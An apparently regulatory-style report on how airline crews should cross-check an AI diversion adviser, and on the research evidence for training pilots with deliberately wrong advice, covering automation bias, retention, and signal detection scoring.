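When an airport is outside the design domain, the display removes its percentage, but the crew may remember it. A crew who saw 90% for an airport a minute earlier may still favour it, and a crew who saw 50% may have ruled out an airport that is now their best option. The two "outside" rows address these opposite mistakes. If only one airport is outside the domain, for example because of strong wind on ice, the crew apply the procedure to that airport and keep the ranking of the others.

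### The procedure against the clock

Suppose an aircraft with one hydraulic fault is holding near its destination when the airport closes. It has 55 minutes of fuel above the reserve. Airports A, B and C are 24, 31 and 38 minutes away, so their deadlines are at minutes 26, 19 and 12.

| Minute | What happens | What the crew do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The adviser shows A at 70%, B at 70% and C at 60%, inside the domain | The pilot monitoring calls "Adviser low" and reads out the deadlines |
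| 1 | The aircraft continues to hold | The pilot monitoring asks for the wind at A, the visibility at B and the runway condition at C |
| 4 | A reports a 20-knot crosswind and rising, B 1,200 metres' visibility, C snow on the runway | The captain rules out C and prefers B |
| 5 | A second hydraulic system fails and the ranking disappears | The pilot monitoring calls "Adviser out", and the crew start the hydraulic checklist |
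| 10 | The crew finish the checklist | The pilot monitoring looks up the landing distance, at least 2,800 metres |
| 12 | The runways are 2,400 metres long at A, 3,200 at B and 2,500 at C | The captain chooses B |

The crew finish seven minutes before B's deadline, assuming the faults don't increase fuel consumption. With only 45 minutes of fuel, B's deadline would be at minute 9, and the crew would finish the same procedure three minutes late. In that case, the crew should use the fallback at minute 5, turning towards B, which has the longest runway and acceptable weather, and finishing the calculations on the way.

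The applicant should time the procedure with pilots who also have to fly, talk to controllers and deal with the fault, and should give more weight to the slower crews than to the average. If half of the crews finish in seven minutes but one in ten needs eleven, a seven-minute limit would be too short for many crews. If the checks don't fit in the time available, the applicant should shorten the procedure rather than just ask pilots to work faster.

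### Checks that repeat the adviser's mistake

If the adviser ranks an airport first because of an outdated runway report, opening the same report on a tablet will not reveal the error. A controller may also read out that report. The pilot monitoring should therefore ask the controller when an aircraft last landed and what its crew said about braking.

The procedure's author should trace the data used in each check back to its origin. The tower's current wind measurement can test a forecast, and the landing-distance tables in the aircraft manual can test the model's calculation. But if the crew and the model both rely on an outdated report that the runway is dry, the tables will give a wrong answer too. A check needs a fresh source for the fact in doubt, as well as a separate calculation.

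### Too many alerts, or too few

Frequent false alerts make crews more likely to dismiss an alert, and EASA notes that poor reliability can lead users to switch a system off. A seven-minute procedure makes this worse because every false alert takes up more of the crew's time.

Designers of satellite navigation limit false alerts in advance. *ARAIM TSG Reference ADD v3.1*, a design document for a newer form of receiver monitoring, cites a permitted risk of losing the service of 8 in a million per 15 seconds. False alerts may account for only part of this risk, which in total amounts to about one interruption in 520 hours. The applicant could set a similar limit for the adviser, such as one false domain alert in 50 diversions, and test whether the monitor still detects enough real domain exits.

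Raising alerts only during diversions would reduce habituation but leave crews less familiar with the procedure. A pilot who diverts once every three years might never see a domain alert in their career. The calls and first actions should therefore be simple, with the rest on a checklist that the crew can find quickly.

### Wrong advice without an alert

Pilots already make one important check whether or not an alert appears. On every Airbus take-off, the pilot monitoring calls out 100 knots and the crew compare their airspeed displays. Airbus' *Unreliable airspeed at takeoff* reports 55 cases of unreliable airspeed between January 2020 and March 2021. In 36 of them, the crew detected the discrepancy and rejected the take-off, though many could have done so earlier.

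Airbus also describes two ways the check can fail. On one A330, the captain's display showed about 55 knots when the others showed 100. The crew noticed but continued the take-off. On another, covers were still on all three Pitot tubes, so the airspeed was missing. The pilot monitoring used ground speed to make the 100-knot call, and the crew took off. They should have asked why the airspeed was missing.

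A routine cross-check for the adviser therefore needs a clear result that requires action:

1. Before opening the ranking, the pilots name the airport they would choose.
2. The pilot monitoring gets the current wind and runway condition for the top-ranked airport by radio and reads out each value with its source.
3. The pilot monitoring asks air traffic control whether the airport can accept the flight.
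4. The pilot monitoring compares the landing distance with the aircraft manual.
5. If any answer rules out the airport, the crew reject it, whatever its percentage.

This could help the crew discover snow at an airport that the adviser rates at 96%. (The display should round this down to 90%, because 100% would suggest certainty.) Asking about capacity would also have revealed the problem at Hanover. If there isn't time for all five steps, the crew should first check whatever would make a landing impossible. No short list can cover everything, so the crew should repeat the check if they hear anything unexpected after turning towards the airport.

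### Manuals, departure with a failed monitor, and reports

The quick-reference checklist should contain the calls, actions and time limits. The operating manual should explain what the percentage predicts and what the adviser leaves out, such as traffic. It should also list the domain limits, data sources, software version and airline settings.

A manual should be specific about roles. In August 2021, Airbus told Australia's transport safety investigators that it had added text about monitoring during take-off to its techniques manual. The passage, which appears in ATSB's *Instruction and guidance for unreliable airspeed on take-off*, assigns the task to the pilot monitoring and lists the displays to watch and what to look for, including airspeeds that disagree or are missing. The adviser's manual should describe the cross-check in similar detail.

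Airlines use a minimum equipment list to decide whether an aircraft may depart with broken equipment. The UK CAA rule on collision avoidance, for example, requires crews to use the system except as this list allows. None of EXP-10 to EXP-19 deals with departures, so the applicant and airline would have to propose conditions for departing with a broken adviser. If its domain monitor has failed, the aircraft could depart with the percentages and ranking switched off and the airport data still available. Leaving the ranking on would be unsafe because it would look normal even after two hydraulic faults. If the whole adviser has failed, the crew need another source of weather and landing data, and a fuel plan that does not rely on the adviser.

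After a flight, crews should report domain alerts, rejected recommendations and any wrong advice that came without an alert. For collision avoidance events, IATA recommends that airlines have procedures for pilot reporting, analysis and feedback, and use flight data monitoring for follow-up. A report about the AI adviser should also include the list it displayed, the source the crew checked and the time of each decision.

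Voluntary reports will miss some failures. Air France had nine crew reports of unreliable airspeed on its long-haul Airbus aircraft between May 2008 and March 2009. After the loss of Flight 447, it searched its flight data and found six more incidents. For every diversion, an airline should compare the adviser's recorded rankings with the later weather and runway reports, within the limits agreed with its pilots. It should then tell crews which alerts were correct.

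## Whether training with wrong advice improves pilots' responses

A cross-check in the manual protects a crew only if they carry it out even when the adviser looks right. Wrong-advice training is meant to build that habit by having pilots practise finding and rejecting deliberately wrong rankings in a simulator. The evidence for it comes from experiments with simpler automation, mostly with students. None of these experiments trained pilots with wrong advice from a machine-learning adviser and tested them later. They give good reason to think such training can help, but they can't show how much an airline crew would gain.

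Part of the difficulty is that "training" covers several things, which cost very different amounts:

- **Instruction** tells pilots that the adviser can be wrong, and perhaps how. A slide about outdated runway reports is instruction.
- **Exposure** lets pilots meet an error themselves, for example a snow-covered airport ranked first at 90%.
- **Practice** has pilots detect and handle such errors repeatedly, with feedback on what they missed.

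### Telling people about the errors

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a direct test of instruction. The 144 participants were students, 48 working alone and 96 in crews of two. On a desktop computer, they kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. A monitoring aid alerted them when a gauge or a point on the map needed a response. Six times it gave a wrong directive, such as reporting a gauge in the red when it was not, and six times it failed to report a real event. The researchers told all participants that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

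The participants received one of three kinds of instruction.

| Instruction about the aid's directives | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | Share followed |
|---|---|---|
| You can verify them | 3.84 | 64% |
| You must verify them | 3.31 | 55% |
| You must verify them, and here is how people come to rely too much on such aids | 2.59 | 43% |

Explaining automation bias to participants cut commission errors by about a third compared with ordinary instruction. Participants who had just heard the explanation still followed more than two in five wrong directives, even though the evidence against each one was on the same screen. The kind of instruction made no significant difference to omission errors. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to report.

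Skitka reports that the explanation also worked better than the order to verify, but this is less certain. If each group contained 32 of the 96 crews and solo performers, the published averages and standard deviations give an F value of about 3.8, far below the 12.8 Skitka reports. F compares the differences between groups with the spread within them. At 3.8, the explanation still did better than ordinary instruction, but its advantage over the order to verify could be due to chance. The other conditions in the experiment could in principle explain part of the discrepancy, but none had a significant effect.

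*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), a journal article on crews and solo performers, also reports fewer commission errors, but no fewer omission errors, after training about automation bias. It appears to cover the same experiment, so an applicant who cites both should count them as one study.

The difference between the two kinds of error makes sense, because a wrong directive appears at a definite moment, when a participant who remembers the warning can check it. Nothing signals a missed event, so participants have to watch the gauges all the time to catch it. The same difference applies to the diversion adviser. Crews have an obvious occasion to cross-check when a new ranking appears, but nothing prompts them to ask about the runway again fifteen minutes after they have turned towards it.

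Two simpler measures failed in the same experiment. Adding the word "Verify" to each directive had no effect, so a similar reminder beside the adviser's ranking would probably do little. Adding a second crew member didn't help either. The co-pilots shared responsibility for monitoring but also had to work through multiplication problems, a reasonable stand-in for the radio work that can occupy a pilot monitoring. Having two pilots on the flight deck is therefore not a reason to skip the training.

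The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, concluding that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that it affects experts as well as novices. This is compatible with Skitka's figures, in which errors fell by only a third. The review's conclusion does rule out a safety case that treats a trained crew as a reliable barrier against wrong advice.

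### Meeting an error before it matters

Researchers in Berlin tested exposure to wrong advice with a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something failed, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. To check a diagnosis, participants had to open the relevant tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for only ten seconds. This task resembles using the diversion adviser more closely than Skitka's gauges do, because checking takes several deliberate steps and some interpretation.

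In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey analysed the results of 23 engineering students, who first learned to find faults without a diagnostic aid. On another day, the researchers introduced the aid, warned everyone that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid then missed two of the ten faults in training for about half of the students and worked perfectly for the others. The students recorded every fault they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback every 20 minutes, which made sure nobody overlooked the misses.

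Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It reported nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Among students who had only been told that failures were possible, 80% also missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. The students trained with misses had also checked the system's readings more often while the aid was silent, about 19 times a minute versus 14.

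When the aid missed another fault later in the session, 22% of the students without failure training overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had it. The students without the training had apparently learned as much from a single miss during the task as they would have from the training.

Pilots can't count on seeing enough bad rankings in normal flying to learn from them. Suppose a pilot diverts once every three years, and the adviser's top-ranked airport is unsuitable for a discoverable reason in 40 of 1,000 diversions. That pilot would see one such ranking every 75 years on average. Most crews would see at most one in a career, so they have to get experience with bad rankings from training.

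The benefit did not extend to other kinds of error. At the end of the session, the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students accepted it. These students were split almost evenly between the two groups, and those with failure training had been no more thorough in checking earlier diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment from their group in which the aid instead gave false diagnoses during training. Students who had experienced these checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard about them, but they didn't watch the system more closely while the aid was silent.

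With groups of about a dozen, a finding of "no difference" is weak evidence by itself, but the mirror-image pattern in the two experiments is more convincing. People seem to become wary of the particular function that has failed. An airline that trained crews only with bad rankings could therefore produce pilots who check the ranking carefully but don't notice that the runway has closed, because the adviser had never failed in that way during training.

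### Checking the data and accepting the error anyway

Checks can also fail in a way that an instructor would not detect by counting the pages a crew opens. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave 88 engineering students a newer version of the life-support task. All had passed a test of finding faults by hand, so they had the skill to catch a false diagnosis. The aid gave half of the students a false diagnosis at the start of the working session, and gave all of them one at the end. The early error served the same purpose as a training exercise, although it came during the work itself.

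Two of the 44 students who had encountered an early error accepted the final false diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. This is the best evidence that experiencing an aid's mistakes helps people reject wrong advice as well as check it, but it is limited because only 11 students in total accepted the false diagnosis.

The change in checking was much smaller than the change in errors. In the groups that worked for two hours, students who encountered an early error opened 97.4% of the information they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others. They did not take measurably longer to decide. Extra checking may therefore take less time than an airline would fear, although the students checked with a mouse click, which is much quicker than a radio call to a control tower.

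Of the 11 students who accepted the false diagnosis, six had skipped some of the information they needed and five had opened all of it. When the researchers questioned them, four of these five seemed to have looked at the readings without properly taking them in, which Reichenbach and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". In the group's previous experiments, up to half of the participants who accepted a false diagnosis had opened all the evidence against it.

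The same thing could happen in a cockpit without anyone skipping a step. The pilot monitoring could ask the tower for the wind, hear "crosswind 28 knots", read it back and move on to the next item, even though the aircraft's limit on the wet runway is 25 knots. A training record would show that the crew completed the cross-check but continued towards an airport it could not use.

One possible remedy is to have pilots state, before they ask, which answer would make them reject the airport, such as "above 25, we don't go". They could then decide by comparing the number they receive with that limit. None of the Berlin experiments tested this, so it is a proposal for an airline to try.

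Careful checking is still worthwhile. In the experiment with missed alarms, students who rejected the final false diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant information on earlier faults, while those who accepted it had opened 49%. This difference came from the students' own habits rather than the training, so it doesn't show whether training can make poor checkers more careful.

### Pilots who trained on unannounced failures

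In *The Effectiveness of Simulating Active Problem Solving in Pilot Training*, Van Leeuwen (2020) studied pilots in a full-motion simulator, but they faced autopilot failures instead of wrong recommendations. Twenty private pilots with instrument ratings received two hours of training on a light twin-engine aircraft and took a one-hour test the same day. During training, every pilot faced the same five failures, each one twice.

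Ten pilots met each failure without warning. They had a general strategy to follow: notice that the autopilot is behaving oddly, identify the faulty sensor or system, work out what it affects, then switch to another source of information or a simpler autopilot mode. The instructor explained the failure and the best procedure only after the pilots had tried to handle the failure. The other ten pilots learned what would fail and what to do about it before each failure.

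The test contained four new failures and two from the training. Van Leeuwen expected the problem-solving group to do better with the new failures and the procedure group to do better with the familiar ones. The averages differed slightly in that direction, but none of the main measures differed significantly. With ten pilots in each group, an experiment would detect a true difference of half a standard deviation less than one time in five, so this result doesn't show that the methods are equally good.

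Of the failures tested, the one most like wrong advice was a loss of GPS that triggered no alert. The autopilot flew straight past a turn while the display looked normal. Three of the ten pilots in the problem-solving group ended up in the wrong place because they didn't switch to radio beacons, compared with five of the ten in the procedure group. That difference is too small to show that either kind of training worked better, but van Leeuwen sensibly recommends that future experiments concentrate on failures without an alarm. A ranking shown with high confidence but based on old data is also a failure of this kind.

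Both groups trained on failures, so the experiment can't show whether failure training is better than none. Its measure of success also would not suit the diversion adviser. Pilots scored well if they kept as much of the automation running as the failure allowed, but a crew whose adviser is operating outside its design domain should stop using the ranking altogether.

Some of the practical problems would affect an airline's programme too. Several pilots were struggling with the autopilot before anything failed, and the problem-solving group solved only 42% of the training failures unaided. People who don't yet know how a system normally behaves can't learn much from its failures. Some pilots also said afterwards that they preferred to stick to their own habits when handling problems on board. The two groups rated their enjoyment of the training at 45 and 44 out of 49, so good course ratings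 would not show an airline that one method works better than another.

Airline pilots may need help investigating a problem after they notice it. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) describes a study in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator while researchers introduced faults in the airspeed, altimeter and heading instruments. According to Stephen Casner, the NASA psychologist who led the study, the pilots were quite good at noticing problems but less good at investigating them. He said airlines don't really teach pilots how to plan an investigation. His team recommended more practice, but the study did not train pilots and measure whether they improved.

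The most detailed advice on conflicting information comes from *Recommended Training Practices to Prepare Pilots to Cope With Information Conflicts* (Carroll, Sanchez and Wilt, 2021). It draws on 51 publications, a questionnaire answered by 108 pilots, and a simulator study in which 36 Boeing 737 pilots met conflicting information. The paper recommends teaching pilots how the systems work, how to search for and weigh evidence, and which biases affect decisions, and then exposing them to plausible conflicts. The simulator results informed these recommendations, but the researchers did not test a training course.

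One of Carroll and colleagues' recommendations fits the adviser particularly well. They suggest that when a piece of information is missing, pilots should assume it contradicts the rest and think through what they would do. They cite research in which people reacted to missing information much as they did to information that agreed with everything else. A crew considering Hanover would notice that the display has no figure for traffic, suppose that the airport is full, and ask. This takes one radio call and doesn't depend on anyone having foreseen the gap.

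### Which part of the training does the work

Knowing that an aid makes mistakes has little effect by itself. The researchers in Chicago and Berlin told all their participants that the aid could fail, including those who then followed it into error. In another experiment, Skitka asked 40 students who had used the monitoring aid how often it gave correct directives. They guessed 82% on average, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed almost four of its six wrong directives.

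Students who estimated a higher error rate for the aid tended to follow fewer wrong directives (correlation −0.44). But they gave their estimates after the session, and people who catch more errors will report more of them. Pilots show a similar gap between what they know and what they do. Aviation Today describes simulator trials in which pilots said an engine-fire message alone was not enough reason to shut an engine down, although nearly all of them had just done so.

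The evidence better supports the idea that exposure teaches people to recognize particular errors. This would explain why missed alarms in training helped students catch missed alarms but not false diagnoses. If exposure made people suspicious of the aid in general, they should have checked the diagnoses more carefully too. There is weak evidence of the same effect among the pilots. When the air data computer failed in the test, as it had in training, those who had learned the procedure beforehand first acted on the autopilot after a median of 24 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for the problem-solving group. With so few pilots, the difference was not significant.

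Engineers can list the ways a Pitot tube fails, and the list stays valid for years, but a machine-learning model can fail in ways nobody has catalogued, and a new version can fail differently from the old one. If pilots learn specific errors, a course on last year's errors may not help them much with this year's. The airline would need to add new examples from its own reports of wrong advice and remove those that no longer apply.

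Practice in checking is the most expensive part of the training, and the evidence for it is indirect. None of these experiments isolated its effect, which would require showing two groups the same errors and letting only one group rehearse the response. The Berlin students who experienced missed alarms also received feedback, so either the exposure or the feedback could have helped. The best argument for practice comes from the students who knew that the aid could fail and looked in the right place, but did not use what they found.

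Exposure does not always require a simulator. Carroll and colleagues suggest putting mock-ups of displays with conflicting information on ordinary classroom slides. For the diversion adviser, an instructor could show twenty rankings in an hour, five of them wrong, and ask pilots what they would check. It would be useful to know whether this works as well as showing two bad rankings in a simulator, which costs much more. The classroom version would show pilots more kinds of error but leave out the workload that makes people skip checks.

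### How long a benefit lasts

All of these experiments tested people soon after they had learned about the errors or experienced them. Skitka's students began the test after a five-minute practice session, the Berlin students went straight from training to the task, and the private pilots were tested on the same day. Airline pilots, however, would have to remember the lesson for months between simulator sessions.

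Pilots may not retain some lessons for even a few hours. The last test scenario for the private pilots repeated, almost exactly, a failure from training that they had already met twice that day. Only a small part of the task had changed, but six of the 20 pilots still could not say what had failed or what the consequences were.

The effect of training with wrong advice could also fade after a long run of good advice. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, half of the students received five correct diagnoses before the final false one, and the rest received 20. The table shows how many accepted the false diagnosis.

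| Correct diagnoses before the final error | No early error | One early error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the students with the shorter run of correct diagnoses. After 20 correct diagnoses, about two hours of work, the early error made a difference of only one student. The numbers are too small to show that the effect faded, and the students with an early error kept checking thoroughly throughout the two hours, which suggests that it did not. But the table does not support the claim that one bad experience protects a pilot through a winter of good rankings.

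Casner expects skills of this kind to fade without use. "It's use it or lose it," he told Inside Science. In the 747 study, pilots who relied on automation remained reasonably good at scanning instruments and handling the aircraft, but had more trouble with tasks that required them to reason about the situation. Comparing airports and questioning a ranking also require such reasoning. The study did not follow the same pilots over time, so it does not show how often they would need refresher training.

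An airline could test fairly cheaply whether the training's effect lasts. In the next scheduled simulator session, it could plant a bad ranking for crews who had trained six months earlier and for crews who had not yet taken the course, then compare their responses. If 60% of the trained crews rejected the ranking just after the course but only 35% did so six months later, against 30% of the untrained crews, the airline would know that the course had worked but that most of its effect had faded.

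Such a comparison is weaker if pilots know what to expect. Van Leeuwen notes that training organisations have a limited stock of scenarios and that experienced pilots find refresher sessions increasingly predictable. If crews hear from other pilots that the adviser is always wrong in the second hour, a high rejection rate would reflect their knowledge of the syllabus rather than their ability to recognise wrong advice.

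### How far the results carry over

The laboratory aids failed far more often than an approved adviser should. In the Berlin training with missed alarms, the aid failed to report two faults in ten, and in the test it failed on three of the 14 faults. Such high rates give researchers enough errors to count, but they also keep participants alert. A pilot who has seen hundreds of plausible rankings, and none that was clearly bad, has much less reason to expect an error.

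The errors in the laboratory were also easier to prove. Skitka's participants knew that the gauges were always right, so any disagreement meant that the aid was wrong. The Berlin students could look up readings that showed whether the aid was right. A crew may have only an old runway report to compare with the adviser, so training must not teach pilots that whatever source they check it against is always right.

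On the other hand, airline pilots know from experience how weather, runways and fuel affect a landing, whereas the students had learned their task a few hours or days earlier. Pilots also have more to lose from a mistake. Their experience could help them recognise a bad ranking when they check the data, but it is less likely to make them check, since reviewers have found complacency and automation bias among experts too.

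Age and experience may also matter within a group of pilots. In the Dutch experiment, pilots with more flying hours reacted sooner to the failures, although the results of two very experienced participants may have exaggerated the link. Older pilots used the most advanced autopilot modes less. If these tendencies are real, the same course could affect a new first officer and a captain near retirement differently, and an average for all pilots would hide the difference.

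The students' tasks never required them to persuade anybody. On a real flight deck, a first officer who finds the error has to say so, and a captain who has already announced a choice has to change it. Skitka's crews had a pilot and a co-pilot, but they were students without rank or a working relationship. A programme for airline crews would have to include that conversation between first officer and captain, and we can learn little from these results about how well people would handle it.

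### Losing trust that the adviser has earned

Training can reduce one kind of mistake and add another. Among the students who worked for two hours with the life-support aid, trust fell sharply after the early false diagnosis. It recovered slowly with later correct diagnoses but never reached the level of the group that saw no early error. Whether the lower trust was good or bad depends on how the students acted on it, and they checked slightly more, which is what a trainer would want.

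The students may also have rejected more correct diagnoses. Reichenbach and colleagues measured checking, trust and acceptance of the false diagnosis, but not how often students rejected a correct one. Skitka's crew experiment likewise focused on the two kinds of error the aid provoked. Someone who rejected all advice would have made no commission errors in either experiment.

Rejecting good advice matters because good advice is much more common than bad. Suppose again that an unsuitable airport is ranked first in 40 of 1,000 diversions. If training raised the share of bad recommendations that crews reject from 25% to 50%, but also raised the share of good ones they reject from 5% to 10%, crews would reject 10 more bad recommendations and 48 more good ones.

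| Out of 1,000 diversions | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations rejected | 10 of 40 | 20 of 40 | +10 |
| Good recommendations rejected | 48 of 960 | 96 of 960 | +48 |

Crews would avoid ten more bad airports but also turn down 48 more good ones. The training would still be well worth it if they replaced each good airport with another nearly as close, but some of those 48 decisions could do serious harm if a passenger was having a heart attack or the aircraft was short of fuel. A test that used only bad rankings would miss the rejected good airports and make the training look like a complete success.

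Doubt has drawbacks even when the crew make the right choice. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier research in which pilots who met conflicting information cross-checked more but were less confident in their decisions. They also cite work in which conflicts lengthened decisions. A crew who spend four extra minutes confirming a sound recommendation use fuel and time they may need later.

The Berlin experiments are reassuring because their effect was specific to the type of failure. Students who experienced missed alarms did not come to distrust everything the aid did. Pilots might similarly learn to doubt a ranking based on an old runway report and still accept one based on fresh data. They can learn that distinction only if training includes both kinds of ranking, with enough correct ones that accepting the advice is often right.

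## Building and assessing a simulator programme

A programme that trains crews to use the diversion adviser has to help them reject bad rankings and keep accepting good ones. The steps are to choose errors from the adviser's known failures, mix them with correct advice, vary the cues and timing, debrief the crews, and retest them months later with errors they haven't seen. No experiment has yet shown how much such training helps airline crews, so the programme also has to include a measure of its effect.

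### Choosing the errors

The developers' test records are the best place to start. They contain wrong recommendations, poorly calibrated figures, missed domain exits and misleading explanations.

| Failure | What the crew see | Evidence they can find | Good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated runway report | Snow-covered airport ranked first at 90% | Another crew's report of poor braking | Reject the airport |
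| Silence after a change | No alert when the chosen runway closes | Controller's reply about the runway | Choose another airport |
| Missed domain exit | Normal ranking after two hydraulic faults | Landing distance in the aircraft manual | Disregard the ranking |
| Missing factor | Full airport ranked first | Controller's reply about capacity | Reject the airport |
| Confidence too low | Nearest suitable airport at 60% | Latest wind, well within limits | Accept the airport |
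| Wrong reason | B ranked above A "for weather", although A's runway is too short | Landing distances for both | Keep B when the weather at A clears |

In the last two cases, the crew should follow the ranking, so pilots who have only learned to distrust it will do badly.

Each simulated error needs to come with evidence that a crew could find in the time available. If the runway report is wrong and nobody on the radio can correct it, a crew who accept the recommended airport have made no mistake. Training can't solve that problem, so the applicant has to address it in the safety assessment.

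The instructor should create errors by giving the real adviser software bad inputs. For example, if the instructor withholds the latest runway report, the adviser will produce the same ranking, percentage and explanation as it would in flight without that report. A false ranking typed over the real one might show a percentage and an explanation that would never appear together, and crews could learn to recognise the fake. To reproduce errors that come from the model itself, the instructor can replay the inputs that caused them during testing.

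### Mixing right and wrong advice

The training team can write each scenario in two versions that differ only in the fact that makes the ranking wrong. Suppose the adviser ranks airport A first at 90%. In one version, snow has fallen there since the last report, and in the other it hasn't. Half the crews fly each version. If 60% reject A when there is snow and 10% reject it when there isn't, they are responding to the snow. If 60% reject it in both versions, they may just distrust the adviser or dislike the airport. Tips from other crews are also less useful, because the two versions begin the same way.

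The cues should vary too. A controller could mention the snow in one scenario and another aircraft's crew in the next. The news could arrive before the pilots open the ranking, or ten minutes after they have turned towards the airport. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, ten pilots who practised failures in an unpredictable and varied way did better in a later surprise test than ten who practised the same failures predictably. The groups were small, and the failures concerned control of the aircraft rather than advice, but the result supports varying the order and form of the errors.

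Practice can also vary too much. In *Negative transfer of training*, Landman, Mol and colleagues (2023) summarise an earlier experiment on practising a procedure, run by their Dutch research organisation, TNO. Training harmed later performance when practice varied either very little or a great deal. For the diversion adviser, instructors could start with two or three variations on the outdated runway report before mixing in other errors.

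### How often the adviser should be wrong

A realistic error rate gives crews too little practice with wrong advice. If 4% of top-ranked airports are unsuitable, a crew that sees ten rankings has only a one-in-three chance of encountering a bad one, and would need to see 100 to encounter four on average. But if half of the rankings in training are wrong, crews could reasonably conclude that the adviser is wrong half the time, and take that view back to normal flying.

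One solution is to use different rates for different purposes.

| Stage | Rankings per crew | Wrong rankings | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom | 20 | 5 | Recognise several kinds of error |
| Simulator training | 8 | 2 on average | Make the checks while flying |
| Retest after six months | 4 | 1 on average | See whether crews still check without a reminder |

These numbers are a starting point for a trial, since no experiment has established the best rate. The number of errors in the simulator should vary between crews, and some sessions should contain none. If every crew gets exactly two, a crew that has found both can stop checking.

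Instructors should tell pilots that the rate of wrong advice in training is artificially high and give them the rate from the adviser's tests. Even then, pilots may act on what they experienced in the simulator.

### When an instructor overrules a correct decision

Simulator time is expensive, so instructors sometimes save it by telling pilots to continue when they have rightly decided to stop. With the diversion adviser, a crew might reject a snow-covered airport and then be told to land there anyway because the next exercise needs an approach. *Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety-Critical Professions* is based on interviews with ten training experts, eight from aviation, whose main concerns included rushed training and instructors who do not fully understand the simulator's limitations.

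Landman and colleagues tested whether overruling pilots does harm. They divided 38 commercial pilots into two groups of 19, and each pilot practised four approaches in a fixed simulator of a business jet. Pilots in one group lost sight of the runway on one approach and heard a terrain alarm on another, and both times the instructor told them to continue. The control group practised without these events.

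In the test that followed, all 38 pilots abandoned the approach when they lost sight of the runway. When a terrain alarm sounded unexpectedly, 13 of the 19 overruled pilots climbed away, compared with 12 of the 19 in the control group. The groups' response times did not differ significantly either. The experiment therefore found no measurable harm. However, with groups of 19, only a large difference would be detectable, and two interventions may be too few to change professional pilots' habits.

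Six of the overruled pilots said that the practice session had influenced their response to the alarm. Two of them climbed, after 6.6 and 4.7 seconds, compared with a group average of 2.7 seconds. The other four continued the approach, including one who had taken the earlier exercise as an official instruction for that airport. The report's abstract wrongly gives the six as 32% of all participants, when they were 32% of the overruled group. Their comments are weaker evidence than the pilots' actions, because seven pilots in the control group also continued the approach without having been overruled.

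The researchers advise instructors to avoid such shortcuts where possible, and otherwise to explain that the pilot's own decision would normally be right. But the instructor in the experiment had already told pilots that they should normally respond to the terrain alarm, and some were still confused. It seems safer to let the crew's decision stand. If they reject the snow-covered airport, the instructor can confirm that they were right, stop the scenario, and move the simulated aircraft to the start of the next exercise.

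The alarm also caused confusion because it sounded at a set distance from the runway, even though some pilots could see that they were clear of the mountains. Two suspected a simulator error. In a scenario with snow at airport A, the temperature, radio calls, outside view and braking should all be consistent with snow, or crews may learn to blame the simulator.

In *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*, Landman, Mol and colleagues (2023) trained two groups of 20 airline pilots to recover from a stall. One group induced the stall themselves, deliberately going past the alarms. TNO found no evidence that this delayed pilots' responses to a later, unexpected stall. An instructor could therefore probably let a crew follow a bad ranking through to the end as a demonstration, provided everyone knows its purpose.

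### Debriefing and retesting

The debrief should start from a recording of the display, the radio calls and the time of each decision. The instructor can then show the crew when the evidence against the ranking became available and ask what they did with it. Instructors should also discuss correct rankings, because otherwise a crew who turned down a good airport may never learn that they made a mistake.

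The reason for each decision also matters. A crew might avoid the snow-covered airport only because they prefer a longer runway elsewhere. They would then have rejected the wrong advice without detecting the error, and the same preference could lead them to reject good advice the next day. Crews should state their reasons aloud when they decide, because their later explanations may include things they never noticed.

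The training team should set aside some errors for the retest before the course begins. One should be a new example of a kind the crews will practise, such as another outdated report. Another should be of a kind they will not practise, such as a full airport. Suppose trained crews reject 80% of airports with outdated reports but 30% of full airports, and untrained crews reject 30% of both. The training has then taught crews to recognise one kind of error but has not improved their checking in general.

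### Scoring rejections of right and wrong advice

Signal detection theory separates people's ability to tell two things apart from their willingness to say yes. Here, a hit means rejecting wrong advice and a false alarm means rejecting right advice. The measure of ability is called sensitivity, or d′:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that pilots reject right and wrong advice equally often, and a higher d′ means that they distinguish them better. Suppose a course produces these results:

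| | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | z(hits) | z(false alarms) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 5% | −0.25 | −1.64 | 1.39 |
| After training | 70% | 35% | 0.52 | −0.39 | 0.91 |

The pilots reject more wrong advice than before, but they have become worse at telling it from right advice. With their original sensitivity of 1.39, they could have rejected 70% of the wrong advice while rejecting only 19% of the right advice.

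A simple count of correct decisions would not show this, because in a test with equal numbers of right and wrong rankings, the pilots would decide correctly 67.5% of the time both before and after training.

The same theory shows how the error rate in training can affect behaviour. To make as few mistakes as possible, a pilot with a d′ of 1.39 should reject 76% of the wrong advice and 24% of the right advice if half of all advice is wrong. If only 4% is wrong, the pilot should reject just 6% of the wrong advice and almost none of the right advice. Real crews should be more cautious than this, because flying to an unusable airport usually does more harm than a longer flight. But a crew that adapted fully to a training session with 50% errors would reject far too much good advice in service.

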